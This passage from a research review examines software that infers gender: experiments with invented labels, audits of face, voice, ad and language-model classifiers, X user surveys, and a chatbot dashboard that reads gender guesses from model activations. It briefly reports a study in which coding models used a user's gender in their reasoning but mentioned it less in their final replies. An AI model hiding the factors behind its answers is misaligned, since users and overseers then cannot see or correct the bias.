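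The search for stable points also reflects a preference for stability that Hacking did not share. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that researchers treat performativity as a technical problem to solve by finding an equilibrium, when institutions should expect to keep responding to it. The objection has some force for gender labels, because a stable point may be what Laimann calls stabilising feedback, while an engineer would see only that the model no longer needs retraining.

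## Experiments on whether a machine's label changes how people see themselves

In the models of performative prediction, ε limits how strongly people respond to a change in the software, but its value must be estimated separately, and experiments can help. Researchers can tell randomly chosen people that software has classified them in a certain way, tell other people something different, and attribute a large enough difference between the groups to what they were told. Nobody seems to have done this with the output of a working gender classifier. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on advertisements, career recommendations and invented ratings of how feminine or masculine someone is.

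### Advertisements as labels

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, reported four studies of behaviourally targeted advertisements, which companies choose based on a person's searches, shopping and other online activity. They argued that such an advertisement can act as an implied social label even if its text does not describe the person, because people who know why it appeared can work out what the advertiser thinks of them. In an article for The Conversation, they compare this to a classic study in which donors who had been called charitable were more likely to give again.

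Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites of their own choice. The researchers then showed them all the same advertisement for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". They told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on demographic facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were the most likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Those in the demographic group were no more likely to want the coupon than students who did not think the advertisement was targeted.

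Every student saw the same advertisement, so the difference must come from what they believed about it. The researchers held the second of the five links (treatment) constant and varied only the third, whether people learned of a label. This is good evidence that learning of a label can have an effect of its own. It also suggests that the effect could not occur in someone like Robin, who never found out that her video app had labelled her male.

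In another of the studies, people who thought their browsing had prompted an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product felt "greener" and were more willing to donate to an environmental charity. The advertisement had not mentioned the charity, so the result is hard to explain as ordinary persuasion to buy something. But the label had to be plausible, as advertisements for outdoor products did not change how people with no interest in outdoor activities saw themselves.

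### Why gender is a difficult case

The result for the demographic group is evidence that "female" in an advertising profile does not affect people in the same way as "sophisticated". A student who hears that an advertiser chose her because she is a young woman learns nothing about herself, whereas an inference from her browsing may seem to reveal something she had not noticed.

An incorrect gender label would be new information, but the person may not find it plausible. A woman who is sure of her gender and finds that an app has listed her as male will probably conclude that the app is wrong. If the effect depends on a label being both new and believable, most gender labels will not produce it. The most likely exceptions are labels given to people who are unsure of their gender, who might find a label inferred from their own behaviour both new and believable. Summers and colleagues did not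 study this group.

The restaurant experiment is also a weaker test of gender labels than it appears. The advertisement implied the label "sophisticated" in all three groups, and nobody asked the women whether targeting by gender had made them feel more feminine. The groups were also small, with about 63 people each if the students were divided evenly. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about half a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects of demographic targeting.

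In a much larger field test of an explicit gender label, Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia advertised a new hard seltzer to more than 135,000 women on Facebook, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Half saw a message saying they should be the first to know about it. The other half saw a message that first told them they were women and then described the drink as being for women. The gendered version did worse commercially, which fits the idea that a correct gender label gives people no new information and may annoy them. However, clicks on an advertisement do not measure how the women saw themselves.

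### Career recommendations and other computer feedback

In doctoral research at Stanford in 2018, French gave women career recommendations presented as the result of analysing all their Facebook data. Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, reports that the recommendations influenced how the women perceived themselves. Petro does not report whether the women's view of themselves moved towards a feminine stereotype, which career advice could test by recommending nursing to some women and engineering to others. The account therefore supports an effect of career labels but leaves open whether gendered labels have one.

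French's method resembles real profiling more closely than the restaurant experiment does. People can check a label against ten minutes of browsing they have just done, but not against years of Facebook activity. A surprising label may therefore be easier to accept when it is based on years of activity. Petro cites interview studies in which people who saw odd inferences about themselves tried to explain them by looking for something they had done.

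Petro's own experiment tested the effects of unflattering labels, such as those implied by advertisements for weight-loss products. Petro assigned 120 people to five groups. Four groups saw advertisements that were either personalised or not and either favourable or unfavourable, and the fifth saw none. The results gave some support to the hypothesis that unfavourable personalised advertisements temporarily change how people see themselves. Petro had expected this to happen because the advertisements would make people feel that they had an audience, but found no evidence for that explanation. It could still be right, because with about 24 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a very large effect.

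It is unclear whether a machine's label affects people differently from a person's. Petro describes two earlier studies, by Walther and colleagues (2011) and by Carr and Hayes, in which participants presented themselves in a certain way, for example as extraverts, and then received feedback. Their view of themselves shifted to some degree whether the feedback came from a person or a computer.

### Invented ratings of femininity and masculinity

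Natalie Wittlin, Marianne LaFrance, John Dovidio and Jennifer Richeson studied gender more directly in four experiments published in 2024. *Women’s anxiety increases over threats to physical femininity, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes them. In the first three, the researchers told 920 cisgender women that image-analysis software based on a neural network had compared their faces with a database of norms for their gender and age group. In fact, the researchers chose at random whether to tell each woman that her face was typically feminine or less feminine than average. Women who were told they were less feminine reported more anxiety.

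In the fourth experiment, 822 women and 752 men recorded and submitted videos of themselves. The researchers said that neural-network software would analyse either their physical appearance or their personality, then told each person at random that they did or did not fit the norm for their gender. The table compares people told that they did not fit with people of the same sex told that they did.

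| Supposed subject of the analysis | Women who heard they did not fit | Men who heard they did not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | More anxiety and lower self-esteem | More anxiety, but no clear change in self-esteem |
| Personality | No clear change in anxiety or self-esteem | More anxiety, though less than for appearance, and no clear change in self-esteem |

Earlier research had suggested that feedback of this kind disturbs men but not women. These results suggest that earlier researchers missed the effect in women because they mostly asked about personality. Wittlin reports in *My Research* that the effect on anxiety remained even when the researchers also reassured women about their attractiveness, which suggests that the women were not anxious simply because they thought the software had called them unattractive.

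Women who received the less feminine rating tended to say that it conflicted with how they saw themselves, and this conflict statistically accounted for the changes in anxiety and self-esteem. The researchers randomized the rating but not the feeling of conflict, so anxious women may have been readier to report a conflict. If the conflict did cause the changes, the women were upset by a label that did not seem to fit them, whereas the consumers in the advertising studies moved towards one that did. Vesterinen's distinction between labels that people find natural and labels they find alien predicts both reactions.

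A change in anxiety counts as classificatory feedback, but it does not show that the women came to see themselves as less feminine, or that they dressed or behaved differently afterwards. "Less feminine than average" is also a different message from "male", because a woman can accept the first without doubting that she is a woman.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the comparison group received a favourable rating rather than no rating. Suppose that women who receive no rating score 40 on an anxiety scale. If women scored 46 after an unfavourable rating and 40 after a favourable one, the unfavourable rating would have caused the whole difference. If they scored 40 and 34, the gap would still be six points, but the favourable rating would have caused it by lowering anxiety. The experiments also had no group that received the same rating from a person, so they cannot show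 whether it mattered that the rating supposedly came from software.

### From feelings to attitudes

Researchers have also tested whether feedback about gender changes what people say about themselves and the world. In *The effect of gender identity and gender threat on self-image* (2022), men whose gender the feedback called into question created more stereotypically masculine images of themselves, while women showed no corresponding effect. The effect was indirect, in that the feedback predicted discomfort about how others would see them, which predicted anger, which predicted the stereotyped images. Anger also predicted images that contradicted the feedback, so people may respond to an unwelcome label by portraying themselves in ways that contradict it.

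The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Overdoing Gender*, published by Willer, Conlon and colleagues in 2013. University students filled in the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a questionnaire about stereotypically masculine and feminine traits, and received a random result. Men told they had scored in the feminine range expressed more support for war, more hostility to homosexuality and more interest in buying an SUV. In a second experiment, men given this result expressed more support for social hierarchies. Women told they were masculine showed no such changes. The two experiments included only 40 to 51 men each.

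Gothreau and Haas (2026), in *A Replication and Extension of Willer et al. (2013), Overdoing Gender*, repeated the test online with a representative sample of 2,774 American adults, 2,073 of them men. They registered their plan in advance and found no significant effect on any of the original outcomes for men or women. If the men were spread evenly over the four conditions, a comparison of two conditions could reliably detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the original experiments could reliably detect only differences of around 0.8 standard deviations or more.

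Gothreau and Haas also tested whether disbelief could explain the result. They gave an additional group ratings that differed from their real scores by only 20 points, so that very masculine men would not get an implausibly feminine result. This made no difference on most of the original measures. Men who had received the standard feminine rating were less supportive of preferential hiring for women, but this effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Without such a correction, twenty independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive.

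The failed replication concerns political attitudes, so it does not contradict Wittlin's findings about anxiety. It does weaken the case that a gender rating affects more than how people feel in the next few minutes. In *Threatening men's masculinity does not make them more politically conservative* (Dolan, 2026), Gothreau is cautious about how far to take this result, describing the wider evidence as mixed and mentioning other teams that have linked threats to masculinity with support for military aggression and hostility to transgender people. A verdict delivered in person may also affect people more than one on a screen. If so, the original result would be a poor guide to labels that people read on a settings page.

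### A working classifier

These experiments used invented ratings. In *Decoding faces*, Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024) instead built a working gender recognition system into an online survey to simulate misgendering. They then asked participants how uncomfortable they had felt and whether being misgendered by a machine was better or worse than by a person. Many strongly agreed that the machine was worse, but there were almost as many responses that it was less bad or no different.

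These answers are hard to rely on. Participants who agreed that a machine was worse also tended to agree that it was better, which suggests that some misunderstood the questions or agreed with whatever they read. Beretta and colleagues also contradict themselves about one correlation, first linking greater discomfort to less effort to express gender through the face, and later to more. They call the findings preliminary. The study had no comparison group of people whom the software labelled correctly, so it could not have isolated the effect of misgendering even if the answers had been consistent.

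In some newer experiments on gender and AI, people attribute genders to machines instead of the other way round. In *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), participants chatted with AI agents for three minutes at a time and judged what gender each one was performing. They were told that their chat partner was not guessing theirs. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people rated an AI manager presented as female, male or neither. In the text-only version, the manager's gender made no detectable difference to how fair, competent or trustworthy they thought it was. An experiment on whether a machine's label changes how people see themselves would be simple to run, since Zaman and Garimella have already shown that a language model can infer gender from chat histories. Researchers could show the inference to half of the users, chosen at random, and compare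 them with the rest.

### What a brief deception can measure

An invented label works only on people who believe it. *Gaining masculine power through guns?* notes that highly masculine men may find it easy to dismiss feedback that they are not masculine. In *Evolving Masculinity Norms Shape Men’s Willingness to Intervene in Workplace Sexual Harassment*, the researchers tried to make their feedback more convincing by saying the test measured reaction times. Wittlin and colleagues' neural network served a similar purpose. If a label shifts believers by 0.4 standard deviations but 30% of participants do not believe it, the average shift across all participants is 0.28. People who trust software less than these participants did would presumably react less.

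The effects may also be short-lived. Petro notes that studies of this kind usually measure what psychologists call the "working" self-concept, which changes from one situation to the next, rather than the fairly stable core self-concept. Researchers who deceive people also normally tell them the truth at the end, as Willer and colleagues did, so the label lasts for minutes, whereas an advertising profile may keep the same label for years. Repetition could strengthen the label's effect, or people could get used to it, and a single session cannot show which.

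Diary studies cover longer periods. Harrington, Overall and Maxwell studied how feeling less feminine, together with a tendency to find feminine roles stressful, undermines self-esteem. They had 207 undergraduate women report how feminine they felt and rate their self-esteem every day for ten days, and 165 do so every week for seven weeks. The diaries track changes in everyday life, but the researchers did not randomly assign how feminine the women felt, and no software was involved.

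Most of the outcomes are also self-reports. Participants who guess what the researchers expect can report feeling more environmentally conscious or more anxious, and they can say they would buy a coupon without spending any money. Actual purchases, or changes in how people present themselves weeks later, would be more convincing evidence.

The samples leave out many of the people for whom gender labels matter most. Wittlin's first three experiments recruited only cisgender women. About 30 people in Gothreau and Haas's sample (1%) identified as neither men nor women, and the main analyses compared men with women. These experiments provide almost no evidence about how non-binary people react to software that has no correct label for them. Surveys and interviews have reached more non-binary people, including some who discovered the gender label a social media platform had actually given them.

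### The links that experiments can reach

Researchers assign labels at random and tell people about them, which creates the first and third links and lets them test whether the fourth follows. Summers and colleagues found that it did for traits such as being environmentally conscious, and Wittlin and colleagues found that participants' anxiety changed after they were told how gender-typical they had been rated. The second link is mostly missing, because participants do not spend months among people or software that treat them according to the label.

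None of these designs can show the fifth link. The researchers choose the possible labels before anyone takes part, and participants can't change them. In the video experiment, the software that supposedly rated the 822 women never made the ratings, so no product or official form would have changed even if all of them had complained that the femininity scale was meaningless.

A company could test part of the fifth link by running two versions of an app for a year, one that showed users their inferred gender and one that hid it. If the company retrained each version only on its own users' data, a difference between the criteria the two versions used to infer gender would show that users' knowledge of the label had changed how the system defined it.

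## Measurements of systems in use: who is mislabelled and what the label changes

Audits measure what labels real systems assign, which experiments with invented feedback cannot show. An auditor gives a system photographs, names or requests with known details and records what it returns. This can establish how often the labels are wrong and whether the system treats people differently because of those labels, which are the first two of the five links.

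### Face classifiers before 2020

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, Ngan and Grother (2015) evaluated gender classification software for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They tested programs from five companies and one university on close to a million visa photographs and police mugshots. The best program labelled 96.5% of the images correctly, and the worst made about three times as many errors. On a set of 240,000 visa photographs, the programs were generally more accurate for men than for women, and their accuracy for women fell after the age of 50. If an operator set the threshold strictly enough to be 99% certain that a person accepted as female was female, the software would wrongly reject 10% of women.

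Three years later, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 faces balanced by sex and skin type. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, the error rate reached 34.7% for dark-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. Both tests classified everyone as either female or male.

In *How Computers See Gender* (2019), Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker tested four commercial services against people's own descriptions of their gender. They collected public Instagram photographs that their owners had tagged with a gender, 350 for each of seven hashtags. Each photograph had to be clear and show a single face, with at least three-quarters of it visible. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each service labelled correctly.

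| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros because every service returned one of two labels, male or female (Clarifai called them masculine and feminine), and neither was correct for any of these 1,050 photographs. Three services labelled an agender person in a "not cis" T-shirt male, and Amazon labelled the same person female. Amazon's labels were correct for 86.8% of the photographs that had a correct label available, but for only 49.6% of all 2,450.

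A hashtag is a better standard than a stranger's guess, but an imperfect one. A trans man may tag his photograph #man, so the groups overlap, and trans men who use #transman may look different from those who do not. The published counts for Microsoft include only 100 photographs of women, so its perfect score is less certain. These limitations could not plausibly explain Amazon's gap of almost 34 percentage points between men and trans men. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that the training photographs included few trans people and a narrower range of men than of women, but they could not inspect the data to check.

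### Newer vision and multimodal models

General-purpose models can now assign a gender from a photograph or a recording when asked. Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, tested four models that accept text, images and sound. These are the percentages of correct answers on two sets of faces and two sets of voices.

| Model | Faces, first set | Faces, second set | Voices, longer clips | Voices, clips up to 15 seconds |
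|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 3n | 98.8 | 94.4 | 80.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 95.9 | 95.0 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4 | 48.8 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%. Some of the voice scores are below that, partly because Elobaid counted refusals and unusable replies as errors. On the first set of faces, three of the models were slightly more accurate for men than for women. Gemini mislabelled 7 of 120 women and 1 of 120 men. Elobaid compared only women with men, so the results do not update the 2019 figures for trans people.

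In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), simple classifiers built on the features that vision-language models extract agreed with a face dataset's gender annotations about 99.9% of the time. But such a figure is only as reliable as the annotations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a classifier trained on labels from other AI models. Its accuracy would measure how well it reproduced those models' labels, which are based on how people look.

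Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, assembled 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who had consented to this use and stated their own pronouns, though pronouns are not the same thing as gender identity. They tested two older but widely used models, CLIP and BLIP-2. CLIP had the lowest error rates for people whose hair matched the stereotype for their pronouns, and it often misgendered others, such as people with long hair who used "he". BLIP-2's error rate was five times as high for people who used "she" as for people who used "he".

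Disability can also affect accuracy. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), gender labels from Amazon and Clarifai were about 7 and 4 percentage points less accurate for people with Down syndrome than for a comparison group. Counting only labels with at least 99% confidence, which might look like a safeguard, widened the gaps to 24 and 15 points.

A model given a third gender label may rarely use it. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used a vision model to label 5,675,715 figures in AI-generated pictures, with "nonbinary" among the options. The model applied that label 332 times, or to about one figure in 17,000. The figures were not real people, so these labels cannot be right or wrong. But if the model labelled photographs of people in the same way, it would still mislabel almost every non-binary person, even with the category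 added.

### Names, stored records and audience profiles

Software that infers gender from a first name can be no more accurate than the records behind its list of names, and those records do not always match what people say about themselves. *A Cracked Mirror* gives a rough idea of how often the two differ. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which supplies people for online studies and records their sex, and compared this record with the gender that 1,047 participants gave in the experiment. The two differed for 34 people (3.25%). Ten gave the opposite answer, and 24 chose neither male nor female, including five or six who preferred not to say.

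Even if name-based software predicted everyone's Prolific record perfectly, it would still contradict what these 34 people had told the researchers, or at least label people who had declined a label. Real software would also make mistakes with names that both men and women use. Some of the 34 mismatches may come from clerical errors or from the difference between a question about sex and one about gender, so 3.25% is not a reliable estimate of misgendering.

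Audience profiles are harder to check because companies do not publish their accuracy. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that outside audits of advertising platforms have reached conflicting conclusions. It also cites earlier findings that labels from data brokers, which buy and sell personal data, were less accurate than a coin flip. That comparison covers demographic labels in general, and doing worse than a coin flip is less damning for a label with many possible values, such as age group, than for a choice between male and female.

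Google gives advertisers three gender labels: male, female and unknown. According to Corpus and Koenecke, users whom Google cannot label are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with low income. "Unknown" is therefore sometimes the least wrong label, but it can exclude users from seeing ads. Advertisers can target users labelled male or female, but cannot target unknown users on their own. If an advertiser runs one campaign for men and another for women, unknown users see neither. This effect of the label follows directly from how the product works.

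### Replies to users presumed male or female

Language models are comparatively easy to audit for differences in treatment because a researcher can send the same request many times and change only the words that indicate the user's gender. The replies cannot be affected by an advertiser's choice of audience or a user's earlier behaviour.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) tested whether language models give men and women different advice on negotiating a job offer. In their main study, they sent 80,000 requests to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, changing the first names and pronouns but keeping the qualifications, experience and occupations the same. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594.

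The models also ranked 25 things a candidate could negotiate. They gave remote work, parental leave and flexible hours a higher priority for women, and company shares, relocation assistance and severance pay a higher priority for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each item with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The more strongly people associated an item with caregiving, the lower the priority the models tended to give it for men (a correlation of −0.71).

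Born and colleagues argue that the models' advice would be statistical discrimination even if it accurately reflected what women and men tend to want, because it applies a group average to individuals who had expressed no preferences. They add that people's preferences partly reflect the jobs and family arrangements open to them. If so, the advice could contribute to what Laimann calls stabilising feedback, with women asking for flexibility more often and later models learning from the result.

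The gap depends heavily on the set-up. In the real conversations that Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used, it averaged only about $100. Born and colleagues' requests contained little except a job, a career history and a gender cue, so the cue may have had more influence than it has in ordinary use. The two studies also used different models.

Other research shows that the choice of cue matters. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct. Requests in the first style tended to produce plainer and less formal documents, while adding a man's or woman's name made no consistent difference. A man who writes "maybe" a lot would get the same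 treatment as a woman who does, so the models are responding to style and need not be labelling anyone by gender. The study used fairly old models.

For the largest of these audits, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models. They indicated the user's gender through a name, an explicit statement or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, women appeared to get more favourable answers under one cue and men under another, and the difference between the two cues was statistically clear. An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 22.6% of the time. Results from names never differed from the majority, which gives some support to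 Born and colleagues' method. However, Tonneau and colleagues used three separate lists of names, so names had considerable weight in determining the majority.

The way a question is asked can also affect the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study in which Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether they asked the model to rate the applicants or rank them made almost as much difference as who the applicants were. The results in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concern race, so they are a reason for caution about method, not evidence that gender has no effect.

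Users would find it hard to notice any of this, because a woman who asks what salary to request does not see what the model would have told a man. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), models that wrote code mentioned the user's gender less often in their final replies than in the reasoning before them. Most of these audits compare only men with women. Non-binary and transgender participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) described some of ChatGPT's replies as condescending and stereotyped, but their reports cannot show how its replies to other users would have differed.

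### Who sees an advertisement

The effect of a gender label is harder to isolate in advertising. An advertisement may reach more men because the advertiser asked for men, because more men were using the site, because rival advertisers had pushed up the price of reaching women, or because the platform predicted that men would click. Auditors can rule out the first explanation by buying the advertisement themselves without targeting by gender.

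Researchers can account for the number of men on the site by running two advertisements at the same time with the same budget and audience. Suppose men make up 60% of the people who see an advertisement for a warehouse job and 45% of those who see one for a shop job. An unusually large number of men online would have raised both figures, so it cannot explain the gap of 15 percentage points. If the two jobs require the same qualifications, differences in who is qualified cannot explain the gap either.

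But even this design does not isolate the label's effect, because the platform may have predicted each user's interest from their browsing without using a gender field. A more direct test is to create artificial users who differ only in their recorded gender. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes a project that did this on four Chinese job boards and collected the recommendations every two weeks. However, an artificial user has little history, so the platform may rely on the gender field more than it would for a real person.

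The most recent advertising audit, by Corpus and Koenecke, followed two real campaigns by a US state agency, which was using Google to advertise a website for people starting businesses and wanted to reach women and men equally. Neither campaign used gender targeting. They differed only in the setting of Google's bidding system, which was set to maximise clicks on the advertisement in the first campaign and further clicks on the website in the second. Over 31 weeks in 2024, excluding users labelled unknown, users labelled male accounted for 55.0% of the views in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. Men had clicked on the advertisement more often in the first campaign, which may have led the system to show it to them more. Corpus and Koenecke could not confirm this because they could not see how the bidding worked.

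They then divided the budget equally between campaigns aimed at each gender label. In the click campaign, spending became almost equal, but men still accounted for 52.2% of the views because women cost more to reach. When they included users of unknown gender, the men's share was 54.7%, too close to the original 55.0% to count as a clear improvement. All these figures rely on Google's labels, so if many of the labels were wrong, the true balance between women and men could have been different.

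Older audits found similar patterns on some platforms but not on others. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) accounted for job qualifications and still found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender, while LinkedIn's was not. Facebook's owner, Meta, has since introduced a system that adjusts who sees advertisements for jobs, housing and credit, so the result for Facebook may be out of date. Corpus and Koenecke also cite a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker in which a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and technology reached more men because advertising to women cost more. In Corpus and Koenecke's education example, which concerns race, advertisements for predatory colleges were more likely to reach Black users than white users.

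Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to isolating the effect of the gender label. *Análisis jurídico de la discriminación algorítmica en los procesos de selección laboral* (2020) reports that they ran 21 experiments with 1,000 invented profiles, half male and half female. Google tended to show advertisements for better-paid jobs to more of the men. Invented men and women cannot differ in ambition or taste, so the difference must have come from how the advertising system, or the advertisers using it, responded to the profiles, though the researchers could not tell which.

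### From different treatment to a changed person

These audits provide good evidence for the second link, but they cannot test the fourth because they included no real users whom a label could change. The profiles that were shown fewer advertisements for well-paid jobs were invented, so they could not become less ambitious as a result. The users in Born and colleagues' study existed only as names in a request.

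Born and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that showing effects on careers would require evidence of what people do over time. There is some reason to expect such effects, since decades of research show that people's expectations before a negotiation influence how they bargain. An audit can measure the difference in a model's recommendations, but the size of the effect also depends on how far people follow the advice, which an audit can't measure. If a model recommends $6,000 less to women and users move their request a fifth of the way towards its recommendation, women would ask for $1,200 less. If users ignore the recommendation, it would make no difference to what they ask for.

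The Google campaigns reached real people, and Corpus and Koenecke counted how many saw the advertisement, clicked on it and used the website. They estimate that running a separate campaign for each gender label would have shown the click-maximising advertisement to over 4,000 more women. The data do not show whether any of those women would have started a business.

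## Surveys and interviews with people who have been labelled

To study the third and fourth links outside the laboratory, researchers have to find people whom software has labelled and ask whether they knew about the label and what they did next. Much of this evidence comes from Twitter (now X), which infers a gender for users who have not entered one and shows it in their account settings.

### Twitter users who looked up their label

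For *Gendering algorithms in social media* (2021), Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues posted a short survey on Twitter for four days in May 2020. The 109 respondents followed instructions for finding the gender in their settings and said whether it was correct. It was wrong for 21 of them (19%). The main comparisons involve very few people, as the table shows. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true error rates compatible with each result.

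| Group | Respondents | Wrong label | Error rate | Compatible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight men | 25 | 2 | 8% | 2–25% |
| Straight women | 37 | 6 | 16% | 8–31% |
| Gay men | 24 | 6 | 25% | 12–45% |

Two more mistakes about straight men would have doubled their error rate to 16%. Even if Twitter mislabelled straight and gay men equally often, samples this small would show a gap at least this large between the two groups about one time in seven. All the non-binary respondents, of whom there were at most four, reported a wrong label. This was almost unavoidable because Twitter inferred only "male" or "female".

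The overall figure of 19% is also unreliable. The survey spread through the researchers' own Twitter networks, and gay and bisexual people may have been more willing to answer it. Only 24% of respondents said they had never given Twitter their gender, and 61% could not remember, so in most cases nobody knows whether software inferred the label or the user entered it years earlier.

Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey in November 2023, reported in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*. They recruited X users through Prolific and kept 1,553 responses, although the number in their abstract is 1,523. The average age was 31, and most participants lived in Europe (61%) or Africa (27%). In the first stage, the researchers focused on the roughly 720 people who did not report having chosen a gender when they registered, including those who could not remember.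 These participants logged in and checked their label.

About 10% said it was wrong, half the rate in the first survey. When the researchers grouped people by sex, the rate was 13% for women and 7% for men. These rates fell to 8% and 4% when they left out people who identified as something other than a man or a woman. The rate was 18% for people who were not straight and 5% for straight people. The gap between these groups was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for sex and gender expression, so the high rate for gay men in 2020, if it was real, may have had more to do with how they presented themselves than with their sexuality.

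Among participants whom the researchers classed as non-cisgender, 40% had a wrong label, compared with 6% of cisgender participants. But the study had many more cisgender participants, so they made up slightly over half of the people with a wrong label (38 of 72, inferred from the totals). Studies that recruit only transgender people therefore miss many of the people such software mislabels.

### Finding the label and changing it

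In both surveys, the researchers supplied the third link by telling people where to find the label. Users would not easily have found it on their own. On X's desktop site they had to go through several menus and enter a password, and the researchers found no way to reach it in the mobile app. Many respondents were surprised that X had inferred their gender, and some called it "odd" or a "strange concept".

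Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues report that many users struggled to find, understand or challenge their label, but they do not say how many found it without help or managed to correct it. Users could edit the label in some cases, but they had to turn off much of X's personalisation to stop it from inferring their gender altogether. A user who objects to the company guessing her gender also gives up some privacy if she corrects the label, because she has to tell the company what her gender is.

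Because of these obstacles, many people with a wrong label probably never learn of it. Like Robin with her video app, they could still react to what the platform shows them, but not to the label.

### Whether a wrong label makes people more hostile

In the second stage of the 2023 survey, the researchers asked all participants whether Twitter should assume their gender, and how they felt about being unable to remove gender from their account. People answered the second question in their own words. Three researchers then rated these answers on a seven-point scale, on which "I hate it" counted as very negative and "Wonderful" as very positive. They did not calculate how consistent their ratings were.

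Mislabelled users were more negative on both questions. Excluding neutral answers and adjusting for sex, sexual orientation, age and use of the platform, their odds of giving a more favourable answer were 37% lower than correctly labelled users' on the first question and 68% lower on the second. If half of the correctly labelled users were above a certain point on the scale, these odds would put about 39% of mislabelled users above it on the first question and 24% on the second. The first difference is about twice its standard error, so it is much less certain than the second. Mislabelled users may mind being stuck with a gender label more than the guess itself.

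Mislabelling cannot explain most of the opposition, though. Among people who took a side on the first question, 74% disagreed that Twitter should assume their gender, and only a small minority of them can have had a wrong label. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that correctly labelled people are mostly indifferent, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. Many people seem to object to the practice without having suffered from it, often because they consider it an invasion of privacy.

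It is also unclear whether the wrong label caused the additional hostility. The researchers did not ask users for their opinions before the users looked up their labels, and someone who already dislikes gender inference may be more willing to call a label wrong. Even if the label was the cause, these questions measure what users think of X's policies, not what they think of themselves.

### A chatbot that displays its guess

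X stores a gender label that users can look up, but a chatbot may have no such record. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a prototype called TalkTuner, which ran on a version of Llama 2, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. As the user talked to the chatbot, a panel beside the conversation showed the model's current guess about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for its confidence. Users could override a guess and have the chatbot answer again.

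The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the guess from the model's activations. To train the gender probes, they had language models write 2,400 conversations in which an imaginary user was male or female. They ended each one with the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" and recorded the 5,120 numbers that each layer of the model computed at the last word. A probe combines these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, as a simple face classifier does with facial features. The best probes correctly classified 94% of the conversations held back for testing.

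"Male" and "female" had separate probes, so both scores could be low, which is impossible in a face classifier with a single score. The researchers had also planned a non-binary category, but dropped it because the generated conversations and the resulting probes had many problems, such as mixing up non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

The unfinished sentence prompts the model to make a guess it might not otherwise have made. Chen and colleagues therefore trained more probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. They used these probes to push the activations in ten of the model's layers towards "male" or "female" while it wrote a reply. They tested this on 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another model, GPT-4, matched the replies to the correct gender in 93% of cases.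 This is good evidence that the difference the probes detect can affect what the chatbot writes, at least on such questions.

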